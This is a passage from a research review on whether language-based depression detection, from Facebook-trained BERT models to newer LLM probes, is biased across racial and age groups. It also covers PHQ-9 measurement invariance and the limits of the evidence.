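Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in markers they didn't examine. De Freitas (2024) replies in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the setting may be responsible, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism may have more reason to keep mental illness private. In Tay and colleagues' terms, the difference would then come from how the groups use the platform. De Freitas also points out that BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia, so newer models might interpret Black users' posts more accurately.

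Other studies also suggest that these markers depend on context. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, the link with depression depended on the kind of memory people described. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* found no link between first-person words and depression in Turkish, where the verb ending usually makes a separate word for "I" unnecessary. A depression probe that relied on explicit pronouns could therefore have a smaller loading in Turkish than in English, even if the model understood both languages perfectly.

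### Whether the questionnaire works the same way in each group

These comparisons assume that a PHQ-9 score means the same thing for Black and White participants, and the evidence for this is fairly reassuring. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* found that requiring equal loadings, intercepts and noise across racial groups (strict invariance) didn't significantly worsen the model's fit in a multiracial American sample (p = 0.21). *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* also supported strict invariance across six ethnic groups in a sample of 23,182 people in the Netherlands.

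Comparisons by age may be less safe. In the American sample, the item about suicidal thoughts had a loading of 0.90 in Generation Z but only 0.36 among baby boomers.

As with education probes trained on the same conversations, an invariance test can't detect a bias that all nine items share, such as one group's tendency to play down every symptom. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* gives some reason to worry about this, although it studied a different instrument. Among British volunteers who met its criteria for a history of depression, a standard set of interview questions identified Black and Asian people less often than White people. The odds of reporting prolonged sadness were 45 per cent lower for Black participants than for White ones.

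### Later work with language models

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) used transcripts of clinical interviews instead of public posts, with a shorter version of the same questionnaire as the outside measure. They compared a fine-tuned model from the BERT family with GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted for a diagnosis. The fine-tuned model's detection rate was 25 percentage points lower for depressed African American participants than for depressed White participants. GPT-4o-mini detected depression better overall, but racial disparities persisted.

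Comparing detection rates among depressed people is a coarse test for DIF, because it matches people only by which side of the cutoff they fall on. Only nine of the African American participants were depressed, so the 25-point difference amounts to about two people. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the Facebook study.

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) averaged Gemma-3-27B's activations for clinical descriptions of mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality to get one vector for each. They also had a language model rewrite every text in the third person, which removes "I" as a cue. Without that cue, a depression probe could be fairer between Black and White users, but they had no demographic groups to test this on, and clinicians had labelled passages of text, not people.

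Zhu and colleagues' results do allow a comparison between kinds of text. In passages from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit, those about each type of symptom scored highest on that symptom's vector. But the passages about mood had a median suicidality score of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for descriptions of mood in the clinical instruments and 0.96 for clinical descriptions of suicidality. This looks like a large difference in intercepts, although Zhu and colleagues describe scores from different corpora as directly comparable. Part of the difference may arise because they built the vectors from the clinical descriptions and then scored those same descriptions.

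Companies may have the best data for comparing groups. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) predicted PHQ-9 scores from private conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.5 27B and put a linear layer on its final activations, which makes the model similar to a probe. Among 422 users it hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67, far better than the Facebook models. They published no results by race, gender or age.

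They also found signs of error in the questionnaire scores. They had Claude compare 750 conversations with the users' answers, and it judged that the conversation contradicted the overall score in 10 per cent of cases, and in a third of cases among users with minimal reported depression. Such errors could distort a comparison between groups. If people in one group admit their symptoms to the chatbot but play them down on the questionnaire, an accurate probe will score them higher than other people with the same PHQ-9 total, and the difference will look like bias in the probe.
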